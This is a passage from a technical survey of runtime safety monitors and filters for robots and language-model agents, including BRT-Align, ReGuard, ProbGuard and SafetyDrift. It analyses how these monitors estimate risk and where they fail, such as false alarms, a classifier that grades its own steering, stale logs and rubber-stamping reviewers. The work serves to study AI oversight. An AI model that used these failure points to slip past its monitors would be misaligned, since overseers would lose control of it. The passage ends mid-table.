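A world model can also be wrong about things that the camera shows clearly. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained one on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The original latent safety filter underestimated the car's speed and intervened too late to prevent a crash.

Two earlier improvements also failed. One trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but the models had all been trained on the same recordings and made the same wrong prediction. The other compares the value function's estimate with its estimate one step later. Both estimates depended on the same faulty model, so they stayed consistent as the car approached the obstacle.

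Cao and Bansal measure the error directly at each step by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Recent errors determine a radius, and the filter uses the lowest value of any state within that radius of its next prediction. For example, if the predicted state has a value of 0.5 but a state within the radius has a value of 0.1, a filter with a threshold of 0.15 intervenes. When the predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter interferes less.

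They tested this on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs under three conditions, they replayed throws that would succeed and throws that would miss. When images reached the model late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best earlier filter. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the filter that relies on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot by treating unfamiliar states as unsafe.

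Their filter can respond only after a prediction has been wrong, so it may miss an error in the last step before a spill. It also wouldn't solve the wax problem, because a model that ignores temperature could predict every colour image correctly while the wax overheats, and the measured error would stay small.

### How many safe actions the filter refuses

An encoder may also discard a danger that is plainly visible. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) used a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball to a goal past a block whose position changes from run to run. The encoder compresses two images (24,576 colour values in total) and the ball's position and speed into 192 numbers. It learns to predict the next latent state, which does not require it to record where the block is.

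To measure the effect, Mootz and colleagues group recorded steps with similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the fraction of safe steps that share a cell with a dangerous step. If one cell holds 60 safe steps and another holds 40 safe and 10 dangerous ones, the overlap is 0.4. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse the whole second cell to stop all the dangerous steps, so it also refuses 40% of the safe ones.

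They compared three ways of using the safety labels. Each filter they tested uses a trained classifier rather than cells, with a threshold set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| What the labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a classifier on top of the world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| the world model itself | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
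| a separate encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had fewer wall collisions, partly because they stopped the planner in most runs.

The fourth column shows why the overall miss rate is not enough to judge a filter. The first filter let through about 2% of all dangerous actions, as designed, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs.

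The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells for the latent state, it fell to about 0.85 for the first design and 0.37 for the third. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data, but it does not measure how cautious a filter has to be. The results also come from a single maze and a single type of world model.

### Changing the unsafe set while the robot is running

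The filters described so far have a fixed definition of harm. If a robot that sweeps a table must keep objects out of the left corner today and the right corner tomorrow, somebody has to label new images and train a new filter.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user supply an image of the situation to avoid. The filter encodes it as z_c and uses

margin = −similarity(z, z_c),

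where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two latent states, after a further network has adjusted them to emphasise features related to failure. A state counts as unsafe if it is similar enough to the example. If the limit is 0.8, a state with a similarity of 0.9 is unsafe and one with 0.6 is not. During training, the program picks random images from the recordings and treats each as the harm to avoid, so the value function learns to handle many definitions.

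Agrawal and colleagues report that the resulting filter performs about as well as one trained for a single definition. But a photograph shows much more than the harm, so an image of a cup on the left side of a table could mean "no cups" or "nothing on the left". The extra network's training determines which features count. Agrawal and colleagues also choose the similarity limit from labelled pairs of images and then apply it to the value function, assuming that errors in the value function are small.

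Words can be more specific. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2025) use what people tell a robot while it is running to update its definition of what is unsafe.

### Forecasting an offensive reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat the text so far as a state and each new token as a step. Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply reachability to this process in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states that lead to harm within the horizon.

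The state z is the output of the language model's 20th layer for the latest token. The unsafe set comes from a classifier of offensive language trained on tweets. If c is the probability that the text so far is offensive, the margin is

ℓ = 0.5 − c.

The safety value function V is the lowest margin from now until the end of the reply. Suppose c is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 after four successive tokens. The margins are 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.1, so V is already −0.3 at the first token, although nothing offensive appears until the third. A small network learns to estimate V from the hidden layer, using replies the language model has already written. A simpler version learns to predict only the margin of the finished reply.

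For Llama2-7b, the main version flagged 98% of offensive replies and passed 75% of inoffensive ones. The simpler version flagged 96% and passed 84%. Llama2-7b's replies to BeaverTails, one of the test sets, were offensive 14% of the time. If the same accuracy applies there, the main version would flag about 139 offensive replies and 215 inoffensive ones in every 1,000, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

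Karnik and Bansal also use the forecast to change the reply. When V falls below a threshold, the program tries random changes to the hidden layer and keeps the one with the highest V. These are the results for the main version on five open models:

| Model | First warning (token) | Offensive replies made inoffensive | Offensive share of all replies, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 | 85% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
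| Llama2-7b | 10 | 73% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 12 | 69% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 7 | 54% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 67% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The second column counts tokens from the start of the reply. Karnik and Bansal say that the warning comes on average 7 to 10 tokens before the harm. A monitor that gives many false alarms can warn early more easily, since one that flagged every reply immediately would always give the earliest warning.

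The last three columns are somewhat inconsistent. If steering made 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive replies inoffensive, the share of offensive replies should have fallen from 1.9% to about 0.6%, but it fell only to 1.7%. The figures are averages over three test sets, and the last two columns come from a single training run, but the averaging can't explain the whole gap. Steering probably also made some inoffensive replies offensive.

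The program searches for the change that gives the highest V, not the smallest sufficient change, although Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B, it samples changes of length up to 100, while the longest hidden state they measured has a length of 80. Steered replies were also less closely related to their prompts, and one from Llama2-7b includes a request to imagine being in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

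One of the two rival methods they tested was SaP, which represents the safe states as a polytope, a region with flat sides. A state is inside if it satisfies a list of inequalities

w₁ · z ≤ b₁, w₂ · z ≤ b₂, and so on,

and SaP moves states that are outside back into the region. It checks where the reply is now and doesn't forecast where it is heading. A polytope also has no gaps, so if two states are safe, every state on the straight line between them counts as safe too. If offensive states lie between inoffensive ones, no single polytope can separate them.

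On Llama2-7b, SaP flagged every offensive reply but also more than 99% of inoffensive ones. Its steering made between 12% and 40% of offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal tuned their own method's steering but ran SaP with its published settings, so SaP might do better if it were tuned for their test.

### What the text results establish

BRT-Align's main limitation is that it doesn't give a probability. Karnik and Bansal assume greedy decoding, in which the language model always chooses the most likely next token. Each prompt then has only one reply, so its risk is either 0 or 1. The sign of V predicts whether that reply will become unsafe. The prediction they call "worst-case" describes only the worst moment of that one reply.

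Chatbots usually choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the most likely reply to a prompt is polite but one in ten random replies is offensive. The risk is 0.1, but a perfect BRT-Align monitor would classify the prompt as safe. To estimate the risk, engineers could generate many random replies to each prompt, record whether each one becomes offensive, and train the network to predict how often that happens, which would make it a safety critic with γ = 1.

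Greedy decoding fixes the reply in advance, so a much simpler method is also possible. A program could finish the reply, check it with the classifier and show it to the user only if it passes. This would be as accurate as the classifier. The forecast is useful mainly when the user sees each word immediately, or when finishing the reply takes too much computation. Karnik and Bansal don't compare their method with this one.

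Another problem is that the tweet classifier both defines harm and scores the results. If steering produces a reply that is still abusive but the classifier labels it harmless, the test counts it as a success. The search makes this more likely because it looks for whatever raises the predicted score. Karnik and Bansal also chose the steering settings using results on the BeaverTails test set, which makes the scores on that set somewhat optimistic. Human readers, or a second classifier not used in the search, could check whether the replies really improved.

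The classifier may also miss serious harm. UltraSafety, one of the three test sets, consists of prompts designed to extract harmful instructions. All five models were safer on it than on the other two by the classifier's count, and even Llama2-7b gave offensive replies only 4% of the time. The models may have refused many requests, but the classifier would also count polite instructions for building a weapon as inoffensive. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their classifier doesn't cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks, and that the method would need a broader one.

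### Learning from consequences instead of wording

The text of an agent's action may reveal very little about whether the action is safe. Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with items costing $30, $25, $20, $15, $10, $10 and $10. It can remove three more items before checkout. Removing the three most expensive leaves $45, which is within budget. If it removes a $10 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $55. "Remove the crackers" is a harmless sentence, but if the crackers cost $10, removing them makes the budget impossible to meet. Blocking the agent altogether doesn't help either, because the cart is already over budget.

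Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, simulate this kind of task. They define the margin by the outcome, such as the budget minus the cart total or a car's distance from the nearest obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with a billion parameters that reads the same text as the agent. By trying actions in the simulator, it learns the safety value function and a fallback policy that corrects dangerous actions instead of refusing them. The same guardrail can protect different agents because it doesn't need access to their internals.

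In the main test, a car steered through obstacles using only a text description of its surroundings. The fallback policy was in control throughout:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training for the task | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, likewise | 40% | 59% |
| trained on a language model's judgements of safety | 44% | 56% |
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% |
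| trained on the simulator's exact state | 85% | 13% |

The third controller had a language model judge whether each action would keep the car safe later on, and those judgements were often wrong. ReGuard instead learned from collisions. Its monitor was still too optimistic, allowing 44% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback policy would fail. It wrongly refused only 1% of the actions that left a way to stay safe.

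Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict whether the next step would cause a collision. They paired it with a fallback policy that had reached the goal 82% of the time when it controlled the car throughout, but adding both to the agent hardly raised its success rate. By the time the monitor predicted a collision, the car could no longer avoid it. The monitor and the fallback policy have to match, because an action is safe only if the fallback policy can still recover from it.

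The shopping results are much weaker evidence. ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, compared with 5 for the same model without the training and 7 for GPT-4o. A program that removes the most expensive items would be the best policy here, so a learned guardrail isn't necessary.

In another test, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated driver, played by a second language model. When it gave advice at dangerous moments, the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. With a driver that responded only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 68% to 57%, and the guardrail learned to stress the danger and write its instructions in capitals. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct steering action in advance, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not how well it recognised danger.

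ReGuard's simulator counts the collisions, which avoids the problem of a classifier scoring its own results. Its value function is still a margin, so it doesn't show how likely a failure is. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues say many kinds of agent still lack one. For the office agent, somebody would have to simulate the company's files, its staff and everyone who might receive an email.

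## Estimating the risk of a language-model agent from its logs

Nobody has a simulator of the office agent's company, but the company has logs of every file the agent has read and every email it has sent. With enough logs, engineers can estimate how often the agent moves from one kind of situation to another, then compute its risk with the methods for finite models, without access to the language model's internals. The result is the agent's risk under the policy it followed when it produced the logs.

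### From log entries to probabilities

ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues that tracks traffic rules with a countdown, works this way. They first posted it in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard. One of their examples is the household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on.

The engineer first chooses yes-or-no facts that a program can read from the log, here the three about the stove, the robot's location and the time. To keep the example small, suppose that each log starts when the robot switches the stove on, and ends when it switches the stove off or its time runs out. That leaves four states:

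- Cooking (the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen)
- Away (the stove is on and the robot is elsewhere)
- Off (a harmless ending)
- Overdue (the unsafe state).

A program then translates each log into a path through these states. If the robot switches the stove on, stirs the soup, goes to the hallway, dusts a shelf there, comes back and switches the stove off, its path is Cooking, Cooking, Away, Away, Cooking, Off. This path contains five transitions, and the program adds each one to a table. Thirty logs might give these counts, which are invented:

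| From | to Cooking | to Away | to Off | to Overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 58 | 12 | 30 | impossible |
| Away | 12 | 24 | impossible | 0 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. But the robot was never overdue in these 30 logs, so the estimated risk would be exactly 0, which is too optimistic for so little data. The usual remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number α, normally 1, to each count:

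Pr(j given i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + α × kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed transitions from i to j, nᵢ is the total for row i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Wang and colleagues add α only to possible transitions. The robot can't switch off the stove from the hallway, and it can't become overdue while standing in the kitchen, so both probabilities stay at 0.

With α = 1, the chance of moving from Away to Overdue is 1/39. If c is the risk in Cooking and w the risk in Away, then

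c = (59c + 13w) / 103 and w = (13c + 25w + 1) / 39,

which gives c = 0.029 and w = 0.098. Smoothing every transition, including the impossible ones, would raise c to 0.055, because the model would then let the robot go from stirring the soup to being overdue in a single step.

ProbGuard computes these risks in advance with PRISM. While the robot is working, the monitor determines its current state, looks up the risk and intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.7 for the stove example. A robot in Away has a 0.90 chance of staying safe, so the monitor would let it continue.

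Smoothing avoids a false zero, but when the logs contain no step into the unsafe state, the computed risk depends mostly on α, a constant that the engineer picked. With α = 0.1 instead of 1, the risk in Away would be 0.011, about a ninth as high.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to agent logs to predict whether tasks succeed, and it gives an interval for every transition probability. With α = 1, its method gives a 95% interval of 0.07% to 9.3% for the step from Away to Overdue. If the other probabilities in that row stay in the same proportion to each other, the risk in Away could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%.

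### How the runs ended

The chain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* has two absorbing states, success and failure, and smoothing applies to both. Some logs end before the run reaches either state, for example because the agent hit a time limit. The method counts the transitions recorded in these logs without adding a final transition to success or failure.

Suppose 100 runs of the office agent reach Holding. In 72 of them the agent finishes harmlessly, in 8 it leaks something, and a time limit cuts off the other 20. Counting the unfinished runs as harmless gives a risk of 8/100, or 0.08. Leaving them out gives 8/80, or 0.10, which is correct if the unfinished runs would have leaked at the same rate as the finished ones.

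That assumption fails if a safety monitor stopped those runs because they looked dangerous. If all 20 would have leaked, the agent's risk without the monitor is 0.28. To estimate that risk, engineers need logs from some runs in which the monitor only recorded warnings, preferably in a test environment.

Logs also go out of date when the agent changes. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a prototype that updates its model while the agent runs. A developer defines the states by hand, and the program revises the transition probabilities from the frequencies it observes. Estimates based on simple frequencies adapt slowly. If a transition occurred in 2% of the first 1,000 visits to a state and then starts to occur in 20%, the estimate is only 3.6% after another 100 visits. Giving recent logs more weight would make the estimates adapt faster but also make them noisier.

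Koohestani learns an MDP and uses the model checker to compute the highest probability of success, which is what the agent could achieve with the best choices. To forecast what the agent will do, the program also has to use data on how often the agent chose each action.

### Warnings on the road

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system in simulated traffic, where the unsafe events were collisions and traffic violations. With the threshold set at 0.3, the monitor intervened only when the estimated risk was above 70%. At that setting, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in safe runs from six scenarios.

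Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But the monitor also flagged 75% of the safe runs at a threshold of 0.5 and all of them at 0.7, so a warning at 0.7 did not help distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones.

In a difficult left turn, the estimated risk of a collision was 42% with the road ahead clear and the car moving, 47% with the road clear and the car almost stationary, and 57% with a vehicle ahead that had priority. If a warning is triggered when the probability of avoiding a collision falls below a threshold, a threshold of 0.7 triggers one in all three states, 0.5 only in the last, and 0.3 in none. The model has few states with intermediate risks, so a small change in the threshold can change the result from no warnings to constant ones.

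Smoothing worked badly for driving. The program records a state every tenth of a second, and the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Suppose the logs contain 9,999 steps in which the car stayed in one state, one step from that state to a harmless ending, and no collisions. Without smoothing, the estimated risk of an eventual collision is 0. Smoothing adds 1 to each count, giving two harmless endings and one collision, which raises the estimate to 1/3.

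Wang and colleagues therefore used the plain frequencies for driving, which treats any transition missing from the logs as impossible. Even so, their formal guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 logs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and they had only 30 per scenario. An event that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in 30 logs. The guarantee therefore does not cover the monitor's probabilities, although its warnings are evidence that it was useful in these scenarios.

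### Stopping a household robot or asking it to think again

In the household tests, the language model GPT-4o mini controlled a simulated robot, and the hazards included misuse of appliances. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs became unsafe and 59.38% completed the task, though a run could count toward both figures.

When the risk was high, ProbGuard either halted the robot or re-prompted the language model, warning it about the danger and asking it to reconsider. At a threshold of 0.9, re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline's completed tasks. Halting cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but only 10.42% of runs completed the task.

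Cancelling runs at random would also reduce unsafe behaviour. It would remove the same proportion of unsafe runs and completed tasks, so a useful monitor has to keep a larger share of the completed tasks than of the unsafe runs. The paper's results work out as follows:

| Intervention | Completed tasks kept | Unsafe runs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| halt, threshold 0.3 | 82% | 72% |
| halt, threshold 0.5 | 69% | 53% |
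| halt, threshold 0.7 | 34% | 13% |
| halt, threshold 0.9 | 18% | 6% |
| re-prompt, threshold 0.9 | 80% | 35% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 100% | 49% |

Halting at a threshold of 0.3 was only slightly better than cancelling runs at random. Re-prompting at a threshold of 0.9 was much better than halting at any threshold that kept a similar number of completed tasks, because a re-prompted robot can still finish its task.

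The last row comes from the 2025 version of the paper. AgentSpec, an earlier system from the same group, checks each action against hand-written rules and makes no forecast. It halved the number of unsafe runs without reducing the number of completed tasks. Re-prompting prevented more unsafe runs but cut completed tasks by a fifth, so whether forecasting is worth that loss depends on how serious the harm is.

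### Where the facts come from

An engineer can see which facts matter for the stove, but this is much harder for an agent that fixes software or books flights. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ProbGuard without hand-picked facts and tested how well it predicted that an agent would fail its task. They used the agent's latest activity, such as a call to a particular tool, as the state, and marked the activities most typical of failed runs as "unsafe".

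Cho and colleagues measured the result with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The rebuilt ProbGuard scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on five sets of logs, averaging 0.641, even though they reported only the best of 20 configurations for each set. Their own method averaged 0.817.

They attribute part of this gap to ProbGuard having too few visits to each state. This is doubtful, because their own model also has one state per activity, plus a starting state. The difference more likely comes from the other information their method uses, which includes message length and error rate in each state. ProbGuard is also meant to predict entry into a state that someone has defined as harmful, whereas the test concerned failed tasks, which often have no single moment of failure. The test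 does show that the procedure loses much of its value when the facts are poor.

A language model could propose the facts instead. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort an agent's actions and observations into categories, then learns a Markov chain from the relabelled logs. This saves work, but someone still has to check that the categories separate dangerous situations from harmless ones.

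Choosing the facts that best predict the agent's next state can leave out facts needed to estimate risk. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed the sensitivity of the data from their model, the accuracy of its next-state predictions rose from 74.0% to 80.9%, but the model could no longer distinguish an agent that had read a password from one that had read a press release. Removing facts often makes prediction easier because there are fewer states to confuse. A model with only one state would always predict the next state correctly but would be useless for estimating risk.

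Even well-chosen facts can be wrong in a particular log, because the program that detects them can make mistakes. Suppose two detectors check each email for personal data, and each misses 5% of it. Both miss the same item only 0.25% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 5% of the time if they always miss the same items. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are correlated. For these two detectors, the bound would be 5%.

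### Five grades of danger

SafetyDrift, the monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori, was posted in March 2026 and deals with harms closer to those of the office agent. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, 5 to 10 times each, which gave 357 runs with 2,947 steps. Their rules reduce the 60 possible combinations of data, tools and reversibility to five grades. From 285 training runs, they estimated the chance of moving between the grades in one step:

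| From | to Safe | to Mild | to Elevated | to Critical | to Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

They also fitted a separate chain for each type of task, and the differences were large:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
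|---|---|---|---|
| research and communication | 100 | 100% | 85.1% from Mild, 96.9% from Elevated |
| data handling | 100 | 80% | 56% to 67%, depending on the grade |
| system administration | 90 | 4% | under 5% from any grade |
| code debugging | 67 | 3% | under 5% from any grade |

The low figures for the two technical types are based on only six runs with violations, so they are much less certain than they appear in the table. A different agent could have different probabilities. Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar patterns with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but they had only 19 runs of it.

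### Does every agent eventually cause harm?

Of the 357 runs, 171 ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain still gives every agent a risk of 1, because it has no state for a finished task.

The Critical grade shows how this happens. An agent there has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and otherwise stays where it is, so its risk x satisfies

x = 0.07 + 0.93x,

and the only solution is x = 1. Now add a state called Finished, and suppose the agent has a 10% chance of finishing before each step. The equation becomes

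x = 0.9 × (0.07 + 0.93x),

so x = 0.063 / 0.163, or about 0.39. The same change to the other grades gives:

| Current grade | Risk without Finished | Risk with Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.37 |
| Mild | 1 | 0.49 |
| Elevated | 1 | 0.39 |
| Critical | 1 | 0.39 |

The 10% is invented, but it is plausible for runs that averaged 8.3 steps. The risk is below 1 as long as a run has some chance of finishing in every grade. Engineers can estimate that chance from the logs by counting how often a run ends in each grade without a violation.

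Using a fixed horizon, as Dhodapkar and Pishori do for their monitor, only partly solves the problem. Their five-step figures assume that the agent will take five more steps. If the agent has a 10% chance of finishing before each step, the five-step risk from Mild falls from about 45% to 35%, based on the rounded probabilities in the table of transitions. ProbGuard's model of the left turn avoids this error because it includes a "destination reached" state, which has a risk of 0.

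### Why "mild" looks worse than "critical"

When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all four types of task, an agent at Mild had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at Critical. Mild states were especially common in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while Critical states occurred in all types of task. The lower figure at Critical therefore does not show that an agent becomes safer when it moves there from Mild.

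A simple example with invented numbers has the same pattern. Suppose the five-step risks are

- 85% at Mild and 97% at Critical in communication tasks
- 1% at Mild and 4% at Critical in technical tasks.

Critical is more dangerous than Mild in both. But if communication tasks make up half of the visits to Mild and only a quarter of the visits to Critical, the pooled risks are 43% at Mild and 27% at Critical. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

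The pooled figure for Mild is about half the true risk in a communication task and more than 40 times the true risk in a technical one. A monitor that applied a 40% threshold to the pooled figures would stop harmless debugging at Mild but let a communication agent continue at Critical.

Pooling also causes an error when the program calculates several steps ahead. Suppose half of all tasks have a 30% chance of a violation at each step and the other half have none. The pooled chance at the first step is 15%, and a chain that uses this figure at every step gives a five-step risk of 56%. The true risk for a randomly chosen task is 42%, because half of the tasks never have a violation. The chain overestimates the risk because it doesn't carry the type of task from one step to the next.

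The remedy is to include the type of task in the state, or to fit a separate chain for each type, as Dhodapkar and Pishori do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends splitting the logs before pooling the counts if statistical tests show that a single chain doesn't fit. But each split leaves fewer logs per chain. With four types of task, the 285 training runs average only 71 per type. The monitor also needs the correct task type. If a communication task is misclassified as system administration, the monitor will badly underestimate the risk.

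### What the monitor's score measures

In 72 test runs, the monitor based on the four separate chains caught 36 of the 38 with violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 without, a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. Its warnings came 3.7 steps ahead on average. A language model that judged each action separately caught 52.6% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

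A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling task before it starts and ignoring the rest, would probably do as well as the monitor. Across all 357 runs, it would catch 180 of the 186 with violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 without (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the mix of task types and violations the same in the test set, so there the rule should catch about 36 of 38 and wrongly flag about 4 of 34, which matches the monitor's results.

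The monitor may have flagged a slightly different set of runs, and it does identify a step at which to intervene. But its overall score gives no evidence that tracking the agent's state adds anything to knowing the type of task. A better test would check whether it can distinguish the data-handling runs that end in a violation from those that don't. Cho and colleagues make a similar comparison for their own monitor, which predicts failure in software tasks. Its warnings were right 85.9% of the time, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been right almost as often.

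Dhodapkar and Pishori's definition of a violation has a further problem. The rules that assign an agent to Mild or Critical also decide when it has reached Violated, using the same three facts. Those facts don't show whether the agent redacted an email. The monitor can therefore be scored as correct for predicting a "violation" in which the agent sent nothing private, while a judge that read the email and correctly approved it would be scored as having missed a violation.

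This may be why every communication run ended in a violation. If the task requires the agent to read sensitive files and then email someone, the agent can't complete it without meeting the definition. The 85.1% forecast from Mild would then largely be a forecast that the agent will do what the user asked.

People could check this by reading the emails without seeing the monitor's grades. The test set should contain about 20 communication runs. If the monitor flagged all of them and readers found that 10 had sent nothing private, 10 warnings now counted as correct would become false alarms. The false-alarm rate would rise from 4 in 34 (12%) to 14 in 44 (32%).

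## Setting a limit and acting on it

To act on a risk figure, someone must first decide how much risk to accept and what should happen above that level. Designers can fix the limit first and then look for the most useful policy that stays within it, or they can derive the limit by comparing the cost of harm with the cost of preventing it.

### The best policy within a limit

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki look for the policy π that

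maximises V_π(x), subject to ρ_π(x) ≤ ω.

Here V is the expected return, ρ is the risk and ω is a limit that the user chooses. Their learning algorithm works with a single score,

ξ × V_π(x) − ρ_π(x),

and adjusts the weight ξ. At ξ = 0 only the risk counts, so the algorithm begins by estimating the lowest achievable risk. If that is above ω, no policy can meet the limit. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps and learns a new policy each time, until the risk passes ω.

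In the first test, an agent crossed a grid of 36 squares to reach either of two goals. Error states filled two edges of the grid, and one goal was next to them. Each move had a 0.21 probability of not going as intended. The least risky policy met the risk limit of 0.13 from every ordinary square and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value, 0.46, exceeded the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that met the limit everywhere.

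The second test was a tank that feeds a distillation column. For 16 steps the controller had to keep the outflow close to a target, while random inflows threatened to push the tank's level out of its permitted range. The table gives the total squared deviation from the target, so lower is better:

| Controller | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| earlier analytical method, schedule fixed in advance | 0.012 | 0.048 |
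| learned, schedule fixed in advance | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| learned, reacts to the tank's level | 0.008 | 0.020 |

The fair comparison is between the first two rows, where the learned controller did better at one limit and worse at the other. The third controller did better mainly because it could observe the tank. When the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, the lowest risk Geibel and Wysotzki reached was 0.062, so a user who wanted 0.05 would have needed a different plant or more sensors.

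A weighted score can also miss the best policy. If we ignore any penalty for leaks, the office agent with its coin toss in Holding gets a return of 10.33 with a risk of 0.067 from reading the full record, and 9.87 with a risk of 0.013 from reading the public file. If the limit is 0.04, choosing the file by a fair coin meets it exactly and returns 10.10. But no weight makes this mixture score higher than the higher-scoring file, so the algorithm would choose the public file, which is within the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki knew that the best policy is often random, but they excluded random policies, partly to keep the agent predictable.

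### A threshold from costs

Suppose that stopping the agent costs 1 and harm costs 50. If the risk of continuing is p, continuing costs 50p on average, so stopping is cheaper when

50p > 1, or p > 0.02.

In general, the threshold is the loss from stopping divided by the loss from harm. For this calculation, p must be a real probability, so the score of a heavily discounted safety critic can't be used. The calculation also treats a hundred leaks as exactly a hundred times as bad as one, which may be false for a company that could survive one leak but not ten.

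Stopping must also remove the danger. If stopping a household robot still leaves a 0.01 chance of a fire, the threshold rises to 0.03.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that the supervisor has to decide now. Suppose the office agent reads the public file and sends whatever it finds, with a risk of 0.02. At the start, stopping the agent and letting it continue both have an expected loss of 1. But the supervisor could let the agent read the file and stop it only if it reaches Holding. That happens one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.2.

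Some people refuse to assign a numerical penalty to harm. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant whose return is its yield. They think the return should not include a penalty for an explosion when human lives are at stake, and prefer to limit the probability of one. The limit still implies a penalty, though. If reward and risk have the same discount factor, a score that gives reward a weight of ξ leads to the same policy as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 times the reward for reaching a goal. The same limit can imply a much larger penalty in one plant than in another, depending on how much yield each has to give up to meet it. People who set a limit without choosing a penalty should at least check the one they have implied.

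### What to do above the limit

A supervisor can respond to a risky action in several ways:

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| mask risky actions | a risk figure for every available action | no action may be left |
| switch to a recovery policy | a policy that can still reach safety from here | it takes over too late, or is itself poor |
| make the smallest change that restores safety | actions that differ by degree, such as steering angles | a small error in the estimate leaves the action unsafe |
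| warn the agent | an agent that understands the warning and heeds it | the agent carries on |
| ask a person | someone with the time and information to judge | the answer comes too late, or the person approves everything |
| halt | a state in which stopping is harmless | the task is lost |

Making only the smallest sufficient change leaves no margin for error in the risk estimate. If a filter turns the steering wheel just far enough to bring the estimated risk down to 5%, and the estimate is 2 points too low, the car drives on with a risk of 7%. Asking a person for approval has a different weakness. Of the office requests that reach Holding, 14 of every 15 would have ended harmlessly anyway, so a reviewer who has to approve them all may soon stop reading them.

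The office model allows a direct comparison. Suppose the agent reads the public file and tosses a coin in Holding. These are the expected results for 1,000 requests, with a cost of 1 for each request stopped and 50 for each leak:

| Rule | Answered safely | Leaked | Stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
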